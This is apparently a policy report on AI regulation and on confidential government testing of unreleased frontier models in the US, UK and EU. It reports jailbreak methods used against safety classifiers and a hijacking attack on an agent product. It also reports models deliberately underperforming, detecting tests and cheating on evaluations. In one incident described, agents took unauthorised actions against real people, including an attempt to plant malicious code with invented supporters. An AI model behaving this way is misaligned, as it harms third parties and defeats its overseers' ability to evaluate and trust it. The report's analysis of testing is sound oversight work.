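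Dickinson's argument is awkward for supporters of early regulation because it uses their own reasoning. If the risk of permanent harm is a reason to hold back a model, it is also a reason to hold back a law that will never be repealed. Economic theory also gives Dickinson some support. In a working paper on uncertain harms, Gans found that making companies pay for harm afterwards works better in many situations than restricting them in advance.

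But courts learn only from harm that has already happened and that victims sue over. That is often good enough for Dickinson's own AI examples, which include defamation, deep fakes and manipulative website design, because money can make up for much of the damage. It is a poor way to learn about the model in the example that does permanent damage of 100. Courts are not fast either, so the pacing problem affects judges as well as legislators.

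Legislators' lack of knowledge is also a much stronger argument against some laws than others. It counts against a law that dictates how developers train models, but much less against one that requires them to test models and report the results, because that would produce some of the missing knowledge. *Radical Optionality* similarly argues that, whether one is optimistic or pessimistic about AI, governments should build up their ability to oversee it now.

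### Rules that can keep up

Legislators can avoid guessing at details by enacting a general duty and leaving the specifics to someone who can change them faster. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a principle, such as that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure, with a rule that developers must follow a particular test protocol. Rules are clearer to developers and easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage companies to satisfy the wording rather than the purpose. Principles last longer, but a developer may not know whether it has complied, and non-compliance is harder for the regulator to prove.

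Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and outside experts closely watch how developers apply them, and adding more rules as knowledge improves. This advice depends on seven assumptions, including that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, that their incentives differ from the public interest, and that regulators know too little to write detailed rules but enough to judge what a company does. The last assumption is the doubtful one, because the offices that would do the watching are small. Without a capable regulator, a company bound only by a principle decides for itself what "safe" means. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge this and call for governments to build up their regulators urgently.

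A law also has to define which models it covers, and lawmakers have often used the amount of computing power used in training. A developer can estimate this before training starts, and it is much easier to check than whether a model is dangerous. President Biden's 2023 order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Schuett and colleagues noted in 2024 that this covered only systems more advanced than any in existence. The EU's AI Act set a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, above which it presumes that a model carries systemic risk.

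A fixed number like this goes out of date in two ways. Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year. A dangerous model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train today is at twice the American threshold. In two years a developer could build an equally dangerous one with 5 × 10^25, half the threshold, without having to report it. Meanwhile, computing gets cheaper, and more companies cross the threshold with models that are by then unremarkable. Lowering the number would catch the dangerous model but also cover more of the unremarkable ones, while raising it would do the opposite.

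The EU's law lets the European Commission change the threshold without new legislation, and also designate models below it. Mehta proposes going further, with reporting requirements that officials review at least once a year and can revise in an emergency, and safeguards that tighten automatically when AI is advancing quickly. The proposal is based on banking regulation after the 2008 crisis, which requires banks to hold more capital when risks build up. Mehta would score each model that a laboratory uses internally by multiplying its training computation, autonomy and reach, with autonomy and reach measured against the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry.

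Such a relative scale never needs updating, but it can understate a danger that hasn't changed. If the most autonomous system becomes twice as autonomous, every older model's autonomy score halves, and so does its total score, although none of those models has become any safer. Any definition tied to the current frontier has this problem. A model that could help someone make a pathogen in 2026 could still do so in 2028, even though it might be far behind the best models by then.

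Duties triggered by capability avoid this, because they apply to any model that has the dangerous ability, however large or recent it is. Mehta would tighten controls as soon as a model crosses a preset threshold on a test for dangerous abilities. But somebody has to run the test first, and the developer cannot know before training whether the duty will apply. Lawmakers can combine the two approaches by using computing power to decide which developers must test, and the test results to decide what those developers must do next. Small developers would then be exempt from testing, so the government would still need the authority to test a model that looked suspicious.

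An expiry date removes bad rules that nobody gets round to repealing. The law lapses after a few years unless the legislature renews it, so its supporters have to defend it again with fresh evidence. Expiry does little to keep a good rule current, since at METR's rate the time horizon would grow a hundredfold even over a two-year law. It also lets opponents end a useful law by doing nothing, which is easy in a divided legislature. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by letting the detailed requirements expire while keeping the regulator's power to test and inspect in force.

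## Why governments want confidential access to unreleased models

Rules that depend on what a model can do require someone to test it. If testing starts on release day, criminals may already have the model by the time officials find a danger. Governments therefore ask developers for confidential access, which lets them use a model, or see information about it, on terms that keep it from the public. Officials often don't distinguish between their reasons for wanting this access, but each reason calls for a different kind. One reason, that governments want to use the best models themselves, has little to do with public safety.

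### Checking what developers claim

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and held it back from general release. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), the head of Anthropic's red team, which attacks the company's models to look for dangers, said Mythos Preview could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities". Opus 4.6, the company's latest public model, had found about 500 unknown flaws in open-source software. Few outsiders could check the claim, and some suspected exaggeration. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* recounts the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, yet no catastrophe followed its launch. Developers have a motive to exaggerate a model's dangers, because doing so is good advertising, but also to play them down, because a harmless model is easier to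 release.

UK AISI had early access and could test the claim. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73 percent of expert-level puzzles that required breaking into a system and retrieving hidden text. No model could solve any at that level before April 2025. The testers also built a simulated company network and estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete the 32 steps needed to take it over. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete them all, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed on another simulated network that included industrial equipment.

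These results support Anthropic's claim of a large jump, but they don't settle how dangerous the model was. The simulated networks had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly protected networks once it was inside them, but that its performance against good defences was not yet known. GPT-5.5 later also completed the attack on the simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, so sceptics had reason to question how unusual Mythos was.

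Private firms can do this kind of check, because it requires a lot of computing power and the model itself with its safeguards off, but no state secrets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, for instance, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor. A government mainly adds accountability here, because elected politicians answer for its testers.

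Governments don't need confidential access to test open-weight models once the weights are public. CAISI tested China's DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. In an earlier evaluation, CAISI found that the best American model solved over 20 percent more software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best, and that DeepSeek's models were far easier for attackers to hijack when they ran as agents. In July, the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, after its launch but before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts the model well below the newest frontier models at hacking.

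### Judging answers that depend on state secrets

Some of an AI model's answers are dangerous only if they are correct, and much of the knowledge needed to check answers about nuclear weapons is classified. A company can't hire a physicist to check them unless the government gives the physicist access to that knowledge. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes one way around this problem. The company worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, to build a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks conversations for signs of misuse. Anthropic used the classifier on real conversations and reported that early data suggested it worked well.

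This kind of testing requires staff with security clearances and, often, classified computers. It also creates secrecy on both sides, because officials can't show the company the correct answers. This is the strongest case for government involvement, since no private evaluator could take the government's place.

The argument that testing requires classified knowledge applies to fewer cases than its supporters sometimes suggest, because much hazardous knowledge is in textbooks and journals, and scientists without clearances can test for it. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 after tests of more than 30 systems, includes a study in which non-experts wrote plans for a virology experiment. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan, compared with those who had only the internet (the margin of error ran from 2.8 to 7.9). If a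 fifth of the internet-only group had succeeded, for example, a little over half of the AI group would have. UK AISI also compared models with people who have doctorates and had some AI-written plans tried in a laboratory, which required skill and money but no state secrets.

OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues more broadly that no American state could fully match the federal government's expertise, resources and access. That is probably true for nuclear weapons, but less obviously so for biology or hacking. The argument also supports the single national system of rules that OpenAI wants.

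### Giving defenders a head start

A model that finds security holes is useful to defenders if they get it first. UK AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a dangerous ability is discovered and when attackers get it. One rough measure is how far open-weight models trail the frontier, because users can remove those models' safeguards. UK AISI put the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months in 2025. It cautioned that the figure might not hold for the latest jumps in ability, such as Mythos Preview's.

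Thirty days of access before release lengthens the head start by about a quarter if the gap is four months, and by about a seventh if it is seven months. That extra time is worth having, but it must benefit the people who repair the software. Private companies run most of that software, and the American testing order gives the government its 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. If the developer keeps to its release date and officials don't share what they find, the government's early access reduces the time those partners have for repairs. The order set up a clearinghouse for sharing information about vulnerabilities, but the Congressional Research Service found it unclear who would pay for it.

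Governments have a better claim to early access when they are defending their own systems. American officials used Mythos to attack their own classified networks to find weaknesses. Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that the model got into almost all of them within hours (Defense One, 2026). An American official later told a journalist at *The Economist* that Warner had misunderstood, so the result is uncertain, but nobody seems to dispute that the exercise took place. This use has support in both parties. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models that are good at hacking (Defense One, *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access*, 2026).

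### Finding holes in safeguards before criminals do

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. If testers publish one, anyone can use it until the developer fixes the flaw. Testing safeguards privately avoids this and also lets developers show testers things that an attacker would never see, which makes flaws quicker to find.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the most detailed account of what such access has produced. CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The testers first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but when they combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the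 flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

CAISI attacked the product after its release, when the public was already using it with these flaws. Early access had helped the team understand how the system worked. The episode is good evidence for working with government testers, but weaker evidence that testing before release catches important flaws.

UK AISI's work with OpenAI began earlier in the process. From May 2025 until the launch of GPT-5 in August, UK AISI repeatedly attacked the safeguards against biological misuse while OpenAI strengthened them. OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes, versions of the models with certain safeguards removed, its internal rules, and the written reasoning of the AI systems that watch for misuse. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. UK AISI filed more than a dozen detailed reports. By the end, beating the whole system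 required sophisticated methods and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack succeeded.

Anthropic gave both institutes similar access. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that testers got past early versions of its safety classifiers by disguising harmful requests, breaking them into innocent-looking pieces or adding false information about the conversation. One jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped only that attack. The company didn't say how many flaws testers found or how long the repairs took, so OpenAI's repair time of one business day may not be typical.

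The *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes how UK AISI found universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. The effort required varied widely. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat one system's safeguards against biological misuse with a publicly known method, while a system released six months later took more than seven hours and a new method. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, and UK AISI thinks robustness depends mostly on how much work a company puts into its defences. It often found jailbreaks much more easily for requests outside biology, possibly because companies design some safeguards to stop only one kind of misuse.

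### Getting the best models for the state

On 5 June 2026, three days after signing the testing order, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI for the military and the intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs these agencies to make the most advanced frontier models widely available to their staff "without delay". It gives them 120 days to revise their purchasing rules and close "the capability gap" between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff.

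Trump also wanted to limit the suppliers' power. Contracts must prevent companies from switching off, weakening or materially changing AI systems that the government relies on unless the government knows and approves. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, though agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year. They should also buy from several suppliers.

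None of this depends on whether a model is safe for the public. The memorandum does require agencies to test that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable, and it rules out using them for censorship or unlawful surveillance. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, dismissed the memorandum's promises about civil liberties as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

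Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told an industry event that the agency wants "access to all the models" and intends to use it, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. He didn't say which companies had agreed or whether the agency had seen an unreleased model. "Access" could mean using a company's online service, running a copy on government computers or testing classified networks.

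The NSA was already trying out Mythos. Officials told *The New York Times*, which Defense One cited, that the agency was testing the defences of American military networks and seeing how well the model found weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026) reports that another NSA official, David Imbordino, wants AI to help analysts sort the enormous quantities of data the agency collects, including intercepted foreign communications.

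A safety tester needs a model for a limited time and may decide that the public shouldn't have it yet, but an intelligence agency wants to keep it indefinitely, with as few refusals as possible. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes how the Pentagon demanded Anthropic's Claude for "all lawful purposes" while the company insisted on keeping some uses off limits. A tester who finds a security hole also wants to report it so that everyone can fix it, whereas an agency may prefer that a foreign government never hears of it.

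The same government body often both assesses AI models and uses them. The NSA's director decides which models count as covered frontier models and also runs an agency that wants to use them. A wide definition would bring the agency more early access, which gives the director a conflict of interest even if it never affects a decision. Britain has a separate testing institute, UK AISI, but the separation isn't complete. According to Axios, the NSA's British counterparts have said they get access to Mythos through the institute.

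### What secrecy protects

There are strong reasons to keep some of this work private. OpenAI's prototypes and internal rules would help rivals copy its safeguards and attackers defeat them. A jailbreak is dangerous until the developer fixes it, and a good test question about weapons may itself reveal harmful information. The model's weights need the most protection, because a thief could run the model without safeguards, and every extra copy is another target. The Congressional Research Service warned that collecting sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could attract attackers too. Testers can reduce that risk by using the model on the developer's own computers.

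These reasons justify withholding particular details, and some apply only for a time. Once a developer has fixed a flaw, it can describe the flaw in general terms, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. A model stops being a commercial secret when the company launches it. These reasons don't require a government to hide who did the testing, how long they had, which safeguards were off, what abilities they looked for or how the model performed overall. UK AISI's report on Mythos Preview gave the number of attempts, the computing budget, the success rates and the test's weaknesses. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* withheld the details of its high-risk tasks but published the results.

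Officials might object that if they publish the criteria, developers will train their models to pass or to stay just under the threshold. That is a good reason to keep the exact test questions secret, but governments can still publish the criteria, as a school publishes its syllabus without releasing the exam. In the United States, even the threshold for a covered frontier model is classified. Governments also have a case for delaying publication of a bad result for the weeks or months that repairs might take, but not for withholding it permanently.

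UK AISI isn't fully open either. When it compared the ten-minute jailbreak with the seven-hour one, it didn't name the systems, explaining that it meant to show broad trends and not to compare developers. The ten-minute jailbreak used a method that was already public, so the danger of revealing it can't be why UK AISI withheld the names. A tester that depends on companies' goodwill has an obvious motive not to embarrass them. Customers would have liked to know which product was which.

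The United States has been less open. The Congressional Research Service noted that NIST's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic didn't provide for public transparency about testing. A June letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

### How much the tests can miss

A short test can understate what a model can do. After its first report on Mythos Preview, UK AISI received a newer version of the model. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version finished the simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. With so few attempts, two equally good versions would show a gap like that in the newer one's favour nearly one time in five. But the newer version also finished the industrial network in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished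 it before. A government that had tested only the earlier version would have underestimated what the developer had by May.

Test results also depend on the computing budget. UK AISI let models process up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments they read and write, during each attempt on a simulated network. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit, so a determined attacker with more money might do better. On UK AISI's separate set of hacking tasks, the model solved all six of the longest ones every time, so those tasks can no longer measure the limit of its ability. Thirty days is also short compared with the roughly three months UK AISI spent on OpenAI's biological safeguards.

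Some models can tell a test from real use. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that they could deliberately do badly when told to, and that methods for catching this worked less well on harder tasks. By late 2025, UK AISI had not seen a model do badly on purpose without being told to. Its tests have since run into other problems. In April 2026, UK AISI described an agent in a closed test environment that worked out which organisation was testing it. In July, UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

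The testing itself can also be dangerous. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge in July, with internet access on and the developers' safety classifiers off. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. Some of the agents' instructions were faulty and made the task look impossible by legitimate means, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with sound instructions. UK AISI couldn't say for certain when the main agent understood that its actions were real. The incident revealed a serious problem with the models, and it happened only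 because a government had permission to run them without their usual protections.

Developers also decide what testers see. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI first, although comparable American organisations had access, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave no public reason. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic did publish its own finding that the new model took severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of simulated runs, down from about 80 percent for Mythos 5. Early access is supposed to let a government check claims like this.

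Findings may also reach the public late. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model as OpenAI's first to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. On 28 September, when people had been using the model for 25 days, UK AISI reported that in simulations it planted malicious code in other people's software without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

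The biggest gap in the evidence is that nobody has shown which of the government testers' discoveries the companies would otherwise have missed. OpenAI's safeguards improved while UK AISI was attacking them, but OpenAI also ran more than 5,000 hours of other tests and worked with other outside partners. Anthropic also pays members of the public to report flaws. Both published accounts come from companies with an interest in making the partnership look good.

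A fairly simple experiment would help show what government testing adds and how many flaws remain. Suppose a government team and a company team test the same system separately. The government finds 12 flaws and the company finds 20, with 6 on both lists. The government has found 6 flaws that the company missed. It has also found 6 of the company's 20, or 30 percent. If its 12 flaws are also 30 percent of all the flaws, there are 40 in total, and the two teams together found 26 and missed 14. The true total would probably be higher, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws.

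## How confidential government testing works

Government testers' findings depend on what a developer lets them see and how long they have to test. In the United States, a developer can voluntarily submit an unreleased model to the government by two routes. The older route is through CAISI. Executive Order 14409 added the second, for models that are unusually good at hacking, and put the Treasury and the security agencies in charge of it.

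### The agreements with CAISI

Anthropic and OpenAI made the first agreements with CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, in August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026.

Under the agreements, CAISI can evaluate a model before release, keep testing it afterwards and do research with the developer. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that by May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that had not yet been released. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

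According to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026), Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a software trade group, welcomed this arrangement and called CAISI "the right institutional home" for the work. A month later, the president chose other agencies to lead the new route and gave NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only a consulting role.

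### One model's path through the order

Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, lets a developer start the process by asking the government whether a powerful model still under development counts as a covered frontier model. But the threshold for coverage is classified, and officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". One person involved told Axios that the government's definition more or less amounted to "you know what I mean". A company that hasn't been told the threshold has to guess whether its model is worth submitting.

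Officials then run the model through a classified benchmark, a fixed set of tests of its hacking ability. Any benchmark will misjudge some models whose ability is close to the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50 successes on 100 tasks (the real tests and threshold are secret) and a model has a 45 percent chance of completing each task. It will reach 50 by luck about 18 percent of the time. With 400 tasks and a threshold of 200, that falls to less than 3 percent. More tasks don't help if officials give the model too little computing power or poor tools, because it will still score below its real ability.

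The director of the NSA decides whether the model is covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A developer that disagrees with the decision can argue with officials or stop cooperating, but it can't appeal.

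If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The terms must protect the company's intellectual property and guard against leaks, hackers and dishonest insiders. The order doesn't define "access." It could mean an account on the company's servers or a copy of the model's weights, and testers could learn very different things from each.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order counts the 30 days back from the day the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Press reports often wrongly count back from the public release instead. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shows the difference, although it was released before the framework was ready. Selected partners got the model on 26 June 2026 and the public got it on 9 July. If the government had used a full 30 days before the partner release, it would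 have had the model from 27 May, 43 days before the public release.

The developer and the government choose the partners together. The purpose is to protect critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. The Congressional Research Service gives infrastructure companies as an example of a partner. Under a separate part of the order, officials are to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order does not define "trusted partner". In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) called for published criteria, because without them nobody can judge whether an organisation qualifies. The law firm A&O Shearman, quoted by Just Security, advised companies to approach the agencies early and position themselves for selection.

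The order leaves most of what happens next open. It sets no limit on how long partners can have exclusive access to the model, and no deadline for the government to give up its access. Just Security notes that a developer and the government could agree never to release a model to the public.

Developers would have to agree, because the order gives officials no power to hold a model back. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes compulsory licensing or clearance before release. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute to support it, and the order relies on none. But section 3(c) restricts only section 3, and the order does not change the powers that agencies hold under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export controls, against two of Anthropic's models.

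### The vulnerability clearinghouse

Finding security holes does little good until someone fixes them. Section 2(d) of the order requires the Treasury to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, with help from the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. AI companies and infrastructure operators can join voluntarily.

The clearinghouse coordinates software scanning so that teams don't duplicate or interfere with each other's work. It also looks for security holes itself, checks whether they are real, decides which repairs are most urgent and helps distribute them. Setting priorities matters because a model can find holes much faster than engineers can fix them. If a model finds 10,000 possible holes, 1,000 of them are real and the engineers can repair 50 a week, the real ones alone will take 20 weeks. Without the checking, the engineers would also spend time on 9,000 false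 alarms.

Section 2(d) does not require agencies to pass on the vulnerabilities they find while testing a covered model, so the testing supports the other part of the order only if officials choose to share their findings.

### What is known of the August framework

The order gave officials 60 days to turn section 3 into a working framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was finished. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that the White House showed it the next day, at a meeting, to a group that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies. Nobody was allowed to scan or photograph the document. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The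 Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders didn't know, including which models the framework covers. Most of what has come out is from unnamed people who attended the meeting or heard about it.

According to those sources, the framework defines a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. Axios reported that the framework does not define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". As written, the definition is broader than the order's threshold, which concerns only hacking, but outsiders cannot tell whether it would include a model that was dangerous in biology and poor at hacking.

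The voluntary American testing scheme excludes open-weight models. This is odd, because testing before release matters most for models that nobody can recall. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, observed that the exclusion also covers the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Chinese developers were unlikely to join the scheme anyway. In practice, the exclusion affects American companies that publish weights. Some of them don't know whether they may submit a model, and they fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved.

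During the review, the model is supposed to be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan took this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would affect more than testing, because companies use their own unreleased models heavily, and one such model was involved in the break-in at Hugging Face. The wording could also refer to government employees, which would make it an ordinary precaution against leaks.

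Officials asked companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. This makes the results more relevant, because the government tests nearly the same model that customers will use, but it leaves less time for repairs. If testers find a serious flaw on day 25, the developer has five days to fix it before the partners get the model, unless it postpones the release. Testing an earlier version would leave more time, but the developer might then change the model so much that the results no longer applied.

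The framework has no process for companies to publicly report harm caused by unreleased models. Officials from several agencies share the review, and no single office is in charge. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) also reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner.

### What companies have said about taking part

The companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan. Some had already been cooperating. Google said in July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that companies that weren't invited would have to decide whether to join a scheme whose terms they hadn't seen.

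OpenAI has been the most open about its reservations. When it limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners in June, it said the government had requested this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it did not want this kind of process to become the "long-term default". *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Anthropic supports mandatory testing, independent evaluation and a government power to block dangerous models, while Google would prefer an industry-backed body under federal supervision to check voluntary audits. The article also quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, who thinks companies have no real room to refuse once the White House sees a security risk in a model.

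Critics on the left and the right share Ji's doubt that the scheme is voluntary. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that the export controls on Anthropic served as a threat to everyone else. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the scheme an involuntary system of preapproval. The dates fit this reading, since OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks after the government acted against Anthropic on 12 June. Anthropic's decision to share Mythos 5.1 with American organisations but not with UK AISI also fits, if companies fear Washington more than London. But a company may also cooperate because it wants the government as a customer.

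### What testers can learn at each level of access

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024), an early and influential paper on access, argues that serious audits need white-box access, along with information such as documentation and the developer's own test results. White-box access lets testers examine a model's internal workings, while black-box access only lets them send it requests and read the answers. Governments have since obtained some of this access and information, so the paper's argument can now be compared with their experience.

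Any government can open an account on the released product and start asking questions. This is the right way to find out what an ordinary customer or criminal can get from a model. A success proves that the model has an ability, but a failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because safeguards may have blocked the request. Suppose a model can complete 70 of 100 hacking tasks but its safeguards block 90 percent of the requests. The tester will see about 7 successes, the same as from a weak model with no safeguards. If someone finds a jailbreak the following week, the 7 could become 70. This access adds almost no security risk for the developer, but it lets the company read the government's secret test questions as they arrive.

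**A version with reduced safeguards** would show the tester the 70, so it is the natural way to measure a dangerous ability. Developers working with CAISI often provide one. If the tester can also use the protected version, comparing the two shows how much the safeguards achieve. The result can still be too low, because the model may detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability, or because a skilled user could get more from it with better tools. The security risk is much higher, since a thief or careless tester would have a dangerous model with nothing to restrain it. UK AISI's July incident happened during tests of this kind.

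**Internal reasoning and documents.** Many models write out steps of reasoning before they answer, and developers usually hide the full text from customers. A tester who can read it may see that a model failed a task because it got stuck, or because it suspected a test and decided not to try. This text is useful evidence, but it can leave out what actually drove the model's answer. Testers can also learn from the developer's documents which data it used, which attacks it has already tried and where it thinks the safeguards are weak, which saves them time. But they can't tell from a document alone whether it is accurate or complete.

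UK AISI had this kind of access when it attacked GPT-5's safeguards, so its testers could see why an attack had failed and adjust the next one. The risk to the developer is mostly commercial, because rivals could train their own models on the reasoning. The Congressional Research Service warned that companies joining the American scheme might face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and attack tests.

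Testers who have a model's weights can run it without the developer watching. They can train it further to remove its refusals or bring out hidden abilities, and they can study its internal activity as it runs. They can also compute a digital fingerprint of the weights. If the developer later lets them check the version on sale, a matching fingerprint confirms that it is the model they tested.

Even with access to a model's weights, testers can't prove that it is safe. Researchers can't yet read most of what happens inside a large model, and a small team that gives it a few weeks of extra training may miss something that a determined attacker would find. This level of access is also the most dangerous if a thief gets in. Testers can work on the developer's computers to keep the weights secure, but they lose some independence because the company may be able to see what they are trying. The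 EU's rule on switching off logs addresses this by keeping the tests private while the weights stay on the developer's computers.

Testers also need more time to make use of greater access. Sending a model a prepared list of questions might take days, but retraining it and studying its internal activity can take months. A government that gets the weights for 30 days may learn little more than one that gets a version without safeguards, unless its staff have practised on similar models.

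### How the American, British and European routes compare

The EU's compulsory powers, in force since 2 August 2026, work in stages. The AI Office may first hold an informal "structured dialogue" with the provider. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can then request the documents the law already requires the provider to keep and any further information it needs to judge compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline.

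Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. When the Office is investigating a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the Act's scientific panel, it doesn't first have to show that the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient.

| | US Executive Order 14409 | UK AISI's agreements | EU Article 91 | EU Article 92 |
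|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the government can get | A covered model for up to 30 days before trusted partners | Whatever the developer agrees to | Documents and information | The model, up to source code and weights |
| Before release? | Yes | Yes | Doubtful for models still inside a laboratory | Doubtful for models still inside a laboratory |
| If the developer refuses | No penalty in the order | No penalty | Fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover | Same fine |
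| Narrow scope | Closed models above a secret threshold | Models that developers choose to share | General-purpose models on the EU market | Same, and only to check compliance or investigate systemic risk |
| Time | 30 days at most | By agreement; about three months for GPT-5 | Deadline set in each request | Deadline for access set in each request, after consulting the AI Board |
| Staff | Shared among several agencies | A specialist institute with about eight times CAISSI's budget | AI Office | 36 in the evaluation unit in August 2026 |

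The main weakness in Britain is that developers can refuse testing, as UK AISI reportedly found in September. The text of the American order has the same gap, though the government's other powers make refusal riskier for the company. In Europe refusal is expensive, but a provider might try to delay the evaluation by disputing what the Commission needs. Since a new model can replace the old one within two months, even a modest delay could leave the AI Office evaluating a product that few people still use.

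The European procedure suits a slow investigation of a model already on the market. It is a poor substitute for the quick pre-launch checks that the American and British routes offer when companies cooperate. The two kinds of access would work better together. If testers with voluntary access found something alarming, they could tell a regulator where to look, and the regulator could then demand the evidence. The testers would need the developer's consent or a legal right to share their findings, because confidential access usually limits what they can pass on.

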